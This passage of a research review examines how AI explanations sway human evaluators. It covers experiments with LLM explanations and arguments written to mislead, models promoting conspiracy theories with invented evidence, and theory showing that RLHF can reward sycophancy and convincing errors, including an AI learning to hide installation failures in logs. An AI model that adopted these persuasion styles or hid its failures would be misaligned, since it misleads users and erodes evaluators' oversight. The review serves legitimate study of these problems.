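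Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, though this difference was not significant. People also took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations, so they had not simply stopped thinking.

Nobody could have verified these predictions from the table. A student with no past failures who studies ten hours a week may still fail, and an explanation that cites the study time would be accurate and reasonable either way. Like the highlighted words in the earlier experiments, it gives sensible reasons that do not establish whether the answer is correct.

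### Confidence and length

As Marusich and colleagues note, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people who read a model's explanation tend to overestimate how likely the model is to be right, compared with the model's own confidence. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Models can easily produce long explanations, so an evaluator who takes length as a sign of care will be misled by any model that writes at length about everything.

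Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar rise in confidence after people saw an explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence, measured on a five-point scale, hardly changed when the AI's answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

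Explanations did not make these students worse at catching errors. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanations. However, half of the explanations were heatmaps, and 27 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

The best-known field experiment on this question took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises through annual competitions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) covers the first round of its 2024 health equity challenge, in which evaluators choose proposals for closer review. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals. Some evaluations took place without AI. In others, the evaluator saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, either alone or with a written rationale (a "narrative").

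Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than evaluators without AI help. The rationale made no difference to how often evaluators followed a recommendation to pass a proposal, or to fail one on objective criteria, which an evaluator can settle from facts in the application. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale.

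These figures measure compliance, not the quality of the decisions. A summary on the website of the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *The Future of Decision-Making*, presented the higher compliance as an advantage and called the version with rationales particularly effective. Later versions of the research compare decisions with a benchmark of quality, with less favourable results. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions and found that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions over recommendations alone. It also found signs that rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

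*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a 2026 version of the study, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject, which substantially increased the number of good proposals they turned down. The rationales also made evaluators less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

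In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than evaluators who had no AI help. In the 2026 version, only those who saw recommendations without rationales did better. It is therefore unclear whether people who saw rationales did better than they would have done alone. But in both versions, adding rationales to the same recommendations increased compliance and did not improve decisions.

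Errors are less clear-cut in this experiment than in the others. A proposal counted as good if an independent panel of experts would have advanced it, but reasonable experts can disagree about a new health project, so some of the wrongful rejections may be differences of taste. Wrongful rejections could also have increased because participants became more willing to reject proposals in general, rather than worse at judging them. The stronger evidence is that the same recommendations improved decisions when they came without reasons.

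Of the 228 evaluators, 156 were community volunteers and 72 were experts with a connection to MIT Solve, although Wright describes the evaluators as experienced. Lane and colleagues found similar effects in both groups, so a lack of expertise does not explain the result.

They also tracked mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for failure were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they had a rationale to read. A specific factual objection gives people something to look up in the application. However, the extra clicking may not have led evaluators to overrule the AI, since people who already doubt a recommendation have a reason to look further.

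### A study in which explanations exposed errors

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues produced the clearest contrary result. They gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. Each question presents a short argument and asks, for example, which of several options would weaken it. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. They paid students for each question they answered correctly.

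In the table, recovery means that the student both rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with ChatGPT's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

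When ChatGPT explained its answers, students followed more of the right ones and corrected more of the wrong ones. An increase in trust alone could not have produced both effects. These students were also the only group to score higher than ChatGPT, which got 60% of the questions right. Even so, they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

The sample was small, with 20 students in each group. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong answers, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% amounts to 16 more corrected answers. That difference would have a p-value of about 0.01 if the decisions were independent, but they all concerned the same four questions, and an unusually revealing explanation of one or two of them could have produced much of the gain. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in recovery across the groups, but they give the same test statistic for accuracy, so one of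 the two may be a copying error. They compare pairs of groups only on accuracy.

They found the opposite pattern when 100 other students solved the visual puzzles. Students with a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The difference between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.055). It is also hard to interpret because the two groups saw different puzzles and answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a small network built for such puzzles produced the probabilities, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

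Cohen and colleagues first released their work as "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In August 2026 they retitled it, removed the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single form of support is best for every task. Their evidence supports the later conclusion better than the earlier one.

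### Why the results differ

Unlike the other tasks, the law-school questions include everything needed to answer them. If ChatGPT writes that an option restates the conclusion, the student can reread the option and see whether it does. By contrast, the readers of ChatGPT's paragraph on Joe Torre had no list of managers to consult, and nobody could tell from a table whether a student had passed. At MIT Solve, rationales raised compliance only on the criteria that depend on opinion. This fits the finding from the maze experiments that an explanation helps when it makes an error easy to find.

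But the chance to check is probably not enough. Bansal and colleagues gave people LSAT questions with short written arguments for the AI's answer, and the arguments did not make people more accurate. Cohen and colleagues reused explanations from that experiment as the expert explanations in their own, and students did much better with ChatGPT's explanations than with the experts'.

One likely reason is the form of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe each option and its relation to the argument in a sentence or two, not just defend its choice. A student whose recommended answer was wrong could therefore also read an assessment of the right one. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only the option it thought best. These different requests could partly explain the contrast between the two tasks.

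Si and colleagues' two-sided arguments also covered more than one answer, but they lowered accuracy when ChatGPT was right. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for each side in turn, so one of the two paragraphs was always an argument for something false. ChatGPT could have commented on each option without trying to make a bad one sound good.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reason, that written explanations are easier to use on verbal problems than on visual ones. With a visual puzzle, a student must make the effort to translate phrases about rows and shapes back into the picture. The written directions in the maze experiments had the same drawback. Model quality may matter too. ChatGPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5, and its comments on the options may have been mostly accurate even when its final choice was wrong.

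Payment may also have affected the results. Cohen and colleagues paid students 10 shekels for each right answer, while Marusich and colleagues paid everyone a flat five dollars. If people check an argument only when it seems worth the effort, those who earn nothing extra for being right have less reason to check. However, the students who solved the visual puzzles had the same incentive as those who answered the law-school questions, so payment cannot explain the difference between those two experiments.

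All these differences occur together, and none of these experiments varied them one at a time. A direct test would show people the same wrong answers to the same law-school questions, but give one group a defence of the chosen option and another group a comment on every option.

### When experts have no answer to check

Specialist knowledge can make up for an explanation that readers can't check from the page, if it lets them reach their own answer. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and people without medical training looked at images of skin conditions with an AI's help. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or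 hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the results suggest that adding explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

Expertise seems to protect people less when a question has several defensible answers. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The specialists faced four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists did not know its preference was random.

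The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's random preferences on the four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final policy recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Both options were defensible, so following the agent did not mean accepting a wrong answer. A coin flip determined both the agent's preference and its arguments, so the experiment does not show whether the arguments mattered or whether the specialists would have followed a bare suggestion.

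Most participants did not seem to notice the agent's influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

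## Experiments with explanations written to mislead

An ordinary system may make too few errors to study closely, but researchers can get as many as they need by choosing wrong answers themselves and telling a model to defend them. They can then see how people respond to explanations written to convince them of something false, but not how often a model would write such explanations without being told to.

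### What misleading reasons add to a wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, people saw feedback from an AI and could change their rating. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others saw the label followed by a reason. Everyone received a mixture of right and wrong feedback. Another 610 people did the same with trivia statements. The researchers generated the reasons by giving GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, either "This is true because" or "This is false because" to complete.

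The table shows the average rating after feedback, calculated from the researchers' regression.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Right label, honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Wrong label, misleading explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | 3.47 | 2.25 |

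A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with a right label, and this effect was 0.32 points larger when the label came with an explanation (p = 0.009). The wrong label lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points, and explanations made that drop 0.40 points larger. The figures for true headlines combine the effects on false headlines with the paper's interaction terms, −1.72 and −0.72, which measure how far the effects on true headlines differ from those on false ones.

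These figures compare wrong feedback with right feedback. The last two rows show what a misleading explanation adds to a wrong label. The explanation moved the average headline rating by about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines, so the label alone accounted for at least three-quarters of the total shift. But the explanation was enough to make people believe false headlines more than true ones, whereas with wrong labels alone they still believed true headlines slightly more.

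Wrong labels had an even larger effect on trivia questions than on headlines, but adding explanations made no significant difference. Perhaps people who have no opinion on a trivia question simply adopt the label, whether or not it comes with an explanation. The paper's abstract mentions only the results for headlines, so it gives too strong an impression of what explanations add.

GPT-3 wrote five honest and five misleading explanations for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked them, favouring those that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words. The researchers then checked the top-ranked explanations and balanced the set, which left 28 headlines. The results therefore describe an old model's better explanations, not its typical output.

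A later experiment found a larger effect when the AI could argue back. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 420 psychology students 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then reconsidered five of their answers. Some discussed each one for up to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to argue for a particular answer, while others saw only a one-line hint that named the answer. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), and the AI always supported the wrong answer. After a conversation, 42% of students gave up their right answer, compared with 17% after a hint.

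The reasons probably account for much of that gap, but two other differences may have contributed. The instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner as "an advisor", and a conversation takes more time and attention than a one-line hint.

### What makes a misleading explanation convincing

Misleading explanations can be less persuasive when their reasons don't support their conclusions. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its being true would guarantee that the label was right. They found that invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones (p = 0.02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines or for trivia. Each headline had only one misleading explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines, which may account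 for some of the difference.

Readers who check the logic may therefore have some protection, much as Si and colleagues' participants did when they noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself. But checking the logic won't expose a false premise in a valid argument. Readers also need some knowledge to see the gap in an argument made of true facts. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and names two real manufacturing processes that supposedly release greenhouse gases. There is no evidence that these processes contribute much to emissions.

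More reflective people were not detectably better protected. The researchers measured reflection with three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and scores did not predict how people responded to misleading feedback, with or without explanations. In earlier research, such scores had predicted how well people recognise false news. Three puzzles are a crude measure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more susceptible to a misleading explanation of a false headline (p = 0.02), though self-ratings may not reflect actual knowledge.

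Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied the style of misleading explanations. Their 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations varied in their form of reasoning, their evidence, their tone and their layout. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for it. Fan and colleagues define the trust gap as

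gap = average trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations − average trust in right answers with honest ones

A gap of zero means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones. Across all questions, the gap was about −0.37, so people trusted wrong answers a little less than right ones.

The misleading explanations that kept trust highest tended to use a neutral tone and cite sources or statistics. In most subjects, flattery and emotional appeals kept trust less well than neutral language. This fits Marusich and colleagues' finding that an extremely persuasive style did not make people follow an AI more often. The ranking of particular combinations of features is less reliable, because about 5,700 ratings of wrong answers were spread across more than a hundred combinations.

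Jones and colleagues found the opposite for flattery. In the conversations they studied, the AI was more likely to succeed if it flattered the student, even when the researchers counted only flattery in its first message. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered students who already seemed friendly to its view. Flattery may also work better in a conversation than in a written explanation.

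Fan and colleagues emphasise a different result. In the roughly 65% of cases where people said their trust depended on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 compared with 4.59). The gap was much wider when people said they had relied on their own knowledge (4.47 compared with 5.76). This difference may not show that explanations made errors harder to detect, because participants gave their reasons after judging the answer. People who recognised an error would often have credited their own knowledge, leaving fewer recognised errors among the cases where people credited the explanation. That would narrow the gap in those cases whatever effect the explanations had.

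Another limit is that everyone saw an explanation, so the study can't show how much people would have trusted the same wrong answers without one. Participants also rated their trust but made no decisions. Someone who rates her trust at 4 out of 7 might accept the answer, reject it or look it up, so the ratings can't show how often people would accept wrong answers.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

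An evaluator who uses the same system many times might learn to distrust it even if she can't find the flaw in any single explanation. Jones and colleagues tested this by having the AI argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how often students who had disagreed with the AI on the fifth question adopted its answer. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, in which students felt unsure about the fifth question and the AI's answer to it was right about half the time. The last two rows come from the experiment with 420 students, in which the AI's answer to the fifth question was always wrong.

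| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confidently right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confidently right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students followed the unreliable adviser much less often than the reliable one. Without feedback, the difference between the two (38% and 48%) was not significant. Students trusted the AI from the first conversation and became more sceptical only when they saw proof of its mistakes. After four proven mistakes, 61% of the unsure students still adopted its answer.

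In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (an average of 4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Students who did get feedback could tell that the adviser was unreliable, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

An adviser that is always wrong would normally disagree with a knowledgeable person most of the time, a clue that people might use in ordinary life. The researchers removed this clue by having the AI agree with two of each student's first four answers, regardless of how reliable the AI was.

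In a fourth experiment, people discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, both of whom were instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser's first four answers were either all right or half right, so no adviser was always wrong, and everyone received feedback. People ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time, counting cases where they had agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%.

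A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. By the fifth question, people adopted the answer of an AI that had always been right 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. However, the human advisers were online participants with no special knowledge of the questions. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The experiment shows that an AI can out-argue an untrained stranger, but it provides little evidence about how an AI would compare with an expert.

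### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

If true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, evaluators would have some protection against misleading explanations even without checking them. This is plausible because true claims usually have more and better evidence, but someone who is free to invent evidence can choose whatever sounds most convincing.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared AI arguments for conspiracy theories with AI arguments against them. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, a total of 3,996 across four studies. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false. An AI then argued for or against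 the theory each person had named, and in most of the studies its instructions allowed it to make up evidence.

In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. In the second, which used the ordinary version, the changes were 11.9 and 12.9 points. The difference between the two effects was not significant in either study, so arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage on average. But in the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

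People's opinions of the AI are harder to interpret. In the first two studies, they rated its arguments for the conspiracy theory as slightly stronger than its arguments against it. But in a combined analysis of all four studies, people rated the AI more highly when it argued against the theory. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

The experiment was designed so that all of these participants were unsure, which may be why it mattered so little whether the AI argued for the right answer. Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements between people and an AI from their four experiments, using only questions where the AI's previous record did not determine whether it was right. They estimate that arguing for the truth raised the AI's success rate by about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident and by about 17 points with people who were 90% confident.

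Most of this advantage came from people who had been right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of changing their minds fell from 82% to 60%. For people who had been wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the interaction with confidence became slightly stronger when they left out conversations in which the AI gave up its position.

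Fan and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 compared with 4.98 out of 7), but slightly more on hard questions (4.73 compared with 4.53). Trust also varied by subject. People trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, and less in mathematics, history and law.

An AI's argument may also help people judge whether its answer is right. In the experiment that compared conversations with hints, when students without feedback had first disagreed with the AI on one of the first four questions, they followed right hints (25%) and wrong hints (32%) about equally often. After conversations, they accepted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. Arguments therefore made students more likely to accept wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers far more, so students got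 better at telling the two apart. This comparison is less secure than the results for the fifth question, because an AI that was right on one of the first four questions was right on all of them.

Some false answers are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The right answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. But on 11 of the 30 questions, neither the AI models nor the human advisers ever gave up.

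In the fourth experiment's final conversations, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with a true answer and 63% with a false one, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The gap was larger for humans, but the two gaps did not differ significantly (p = 0.27), so this is not clear evidence that AI weakens the advantage of truth. GPT-5 was about as successful with false answers as people were with true ones.

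Only Danry and colleagues report that misleading explanations generally change people's ratings more than honest ones do, as their title claims. They did not preregister this comparison, and the result has a simpler explanation. If people already lean towards the right answer, an honest explanation agrees with them and leaves them little room to move, while a misleading one can move them a long way. The paper also reports its effects inconsistently, with the text giving 0.40 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but the table giving 0.29 for headlines and 0.40 for trivia.

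In all these experiments, nobody challenged the false argument unless the listener did. Researchers who study debate between two AI advocates hope that adding an opponent will give the truth a larger advantage.

### Restricting the model to true statements

In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it now raised belief by only 4.6. The share of clearly false claims in the arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% in the second study to 5.9%.

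Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the conspiracy as instructed. Often it started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these cases belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in the second study. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, so an evaluator who checked every sentence might find nothing false.

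The researchers did not register the third study separately, and its participants were not the same people as in the second. But they randomly assigned people to hear arguments for or against the theory, so the difference between 11.0 and 4.6 is better evidence than the drop from one study to the next.

The fourth study gave four newer models, with their usual safeguards in place, permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction to promote the conspiracy and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 followed it in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

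This study also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, that share did not rise significantly with any of the four models, although three of them clearly raised belief in it. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public than about what they report believing. Changes in reported belief may therefore overstate how much a misleading argument changes what people do.

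Corrections worked well. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second study, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The conditions were favourable for a correction, because it came within minutes and the model giving it had the whole first conversation, including the instruction to mislead.

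## Why training on human approval can reward convincing errors

In the last set of experiments, researchers asked for the misleading explanations, but training on approval could produce convincing errors without such a request. How much a model gains from these errors depends on how often it is right and how well its evaluators can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What approval rewards

A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes the trade-off visible. Suppose training rewards an AI each time an evaluator accepts its answer. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, and h and f the shares of right and wrong answers that she accepts. Her approval rate is then

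a = p·h + (1 − p)·f

If the AI gets more answers right, approval rises at the rate h − f, the evaluator's discernment, because each new right answer replaces a wrong one that she might have accepted anyway. If the AI's errors become more convincing, approval rises at the rate 1 − p, because the change affects only wrong answers. The table shows how much a rise of 10 percentage points in p or in f adds to approval when h is 90%.

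| Right answers (p) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Gain from raising p | Gain from raising f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 6 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 70% | 2 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 30% | 6 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 70% | 2 points | 1 point |

Convincing errors weaken the reward for accuracy. In the first two rows, as f rises from 30% to 70%, the gain from being right more often falls by two-thirds, while the gain from making errors even more convincing stays the same. Explanations can also weaken the reward for accuracy. The hypothetical evaluator's discernment fell from 45 points to 22.5 when she saw explanations, so she would reward each additional right answer half as much.

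The last two rows are more reassuring, because an AI that is right 90% of the time makes few errors and so gains little by disguising them. But 90% is an average, and the same AI might be right on only 30% of the hardest questions. On those questions, making errors more convincing would raise approval seven times as much as the average suggests. A confident tone or a tidy argument may also make right answers more acceptable. If it raises both h and f by 5 points, approval rises by 5 points whatever p is. Training could then favour the style mainly for its effect on right answers, and wrong answers would become more convincing as a side effect.

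The formula leaves out how hard each change is to achieve. It also treats approval as a yes or no, whereas RLHF usually works from comparisons between two responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the process more exactly. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward model's score is r, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

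The same training can increase or reduce convincing errors, depending on whether the reward model scores them above or below right answers. Suppose a model gives a convincing wrong answer 20% of the time and a right answer otherwise. If the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher, training raises its share to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If the wrong answer starts at 2%, training with β = 1 raises it only to about 5%. If the reward model scores the wrong answer one point lower, training with β = 1 reduces its share from 20% to 8%.

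A standard reward model learns its scores from people's comparisons. It works with the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to another, which gives lopsided preferences a lot of weight. Suppose raters favour the sycophantic response by 60% to 40% in nine comparisons out of ten, and favour the correction by 99% to 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds then slightly favour correction. Blatant errors can therefore pull the scores towards accuracy even if raters usually prefer the sycophantic response, but errors that few raters recognise don't have this effect.

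### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

An evaluator may also approve of bad work because she never saw what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case mathematically. In its model, an AI carries out a task in several steps, and the evaluator compares records, such as log files, that may leave things out. She judges each record by the average value of the events that could have produced it. Standard RLHF treats her judgments as if she had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it favours the behaviour that looks best to her, which need not be the best available.

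Call the average true value of a way of behaving J, and its average value in her eyes J_obs. Lang and colleagues define her overestimation error as the amount by which a piece of work looks better than it is, or zero if it looks worse. Her underestimation error is the reverse. Averaged over all the work, with E⁺ for overestimation and E⁻ for underestimation,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

They then define two failures by comparison with the best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI's work looks better to the evaluator and she overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, she underestimates the work less, but the work itself is worse. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

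If the best behaviour and the best-looking behaviour differ, RLHF must produce at least one of these failures. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side can grow only if E⁺ rises, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ falls, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

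In one of their examples, an AI installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. It can let any error message appear in the log or suppress it. Suppose the AI loses 5 points for a failed installation and 1 more for hiding the failure. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppresses errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator doesn't know whether the AI hid a failure (a loss of 6 points) or never tried to install it (no loss).

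If the evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability q, she deducts 6q points for it. She deducts 5 points for a visible failure, so hiding the error earns a higher score whenever q is below 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who puts the probability at 50% deducts only 3 points for a hidden failure that warrants 6. When Lang and colleagues ran RLHF with a simulated evaluator who held this belief, the AI learned to suppress the error messages.

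Being more suspicious does not necessarily help the evaluator. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the AI would do best to stop after installing the driver. If the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, she deducts 5.4 points even when the AI has honestly stopped. Attempting the installation and letting the likely failure show then looks better to her, and the simulated training produced this behavior, which is an example of overjustification.

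Lang and colleagues also gave the training algorithm exact information about what the evaluator could see and what she believed. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, while standard RLHF reached it in none. But nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs that precisely, and in some cases many different goals would fit her feedback equally well.

The theorem shows that a gap between looking good and being good must lead to one of these failures, but not how large or common the gap is. The work involved no human participants. The evaluator in the theory is never persuaded, because the log depends only on events. Lang and colleagues set aside the case in which an AI reports on its own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and claims false gains. An explanation is a report of this kind, so the theory doesn't cover persuasion through explanations, which is the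 influence that matters most here.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this sort of gap in real ratings. They used 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness, from a dataset Anthropic had used to train its assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model used these labels to predict which response the person had preferred, and it was right for 71.3% of the pairs that were not used to fit it.

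Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also counted in a response's favour in the main analysis. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. This part of the study measured only preference. A rater may have noticed that the agreeable response was wrong and liked it anyway, or the question may have been a matter of opinion with no error to notice.

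Another part of the study by Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people detect errors. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user who states one and asks for a comment. Crowd-workers chose between a response that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair. They were not the user, so they had no statement of their own to defend, and they could not look anything up.

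The workers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Those who chose the sycophantic response had probably failed to see the error, although they were asked which response they preferred, not which was true. The test was also severe, because the sycophantic responses were selected for persuasiveness in a way that ordinary mistakes are not. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

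The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made similar choices. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic response, which gave reasons for the wrong answer, above a correction without an explanation. Explanations helped corrections too. Corrections that included one usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

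Sharma and colleagues then tested how a reward model like this one selects answers. They told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, generated 4,096 responses to each, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. Its picks were less sycophantic than the model's typical response. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picks still endorsed the error, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical reward model that always favours truthful responses. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a false response when a truthful one was available.

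The effects on ordinary answers were mixed. When the same reward model chose among up to 32 responses from a model with no instruction to agree, two of the three forms of sycophancy that the researchers measured became less common. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback towards what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy existed before that stage, so RLHF cannot have been its only source.

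Newer reward models show a similar weakness. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with several publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

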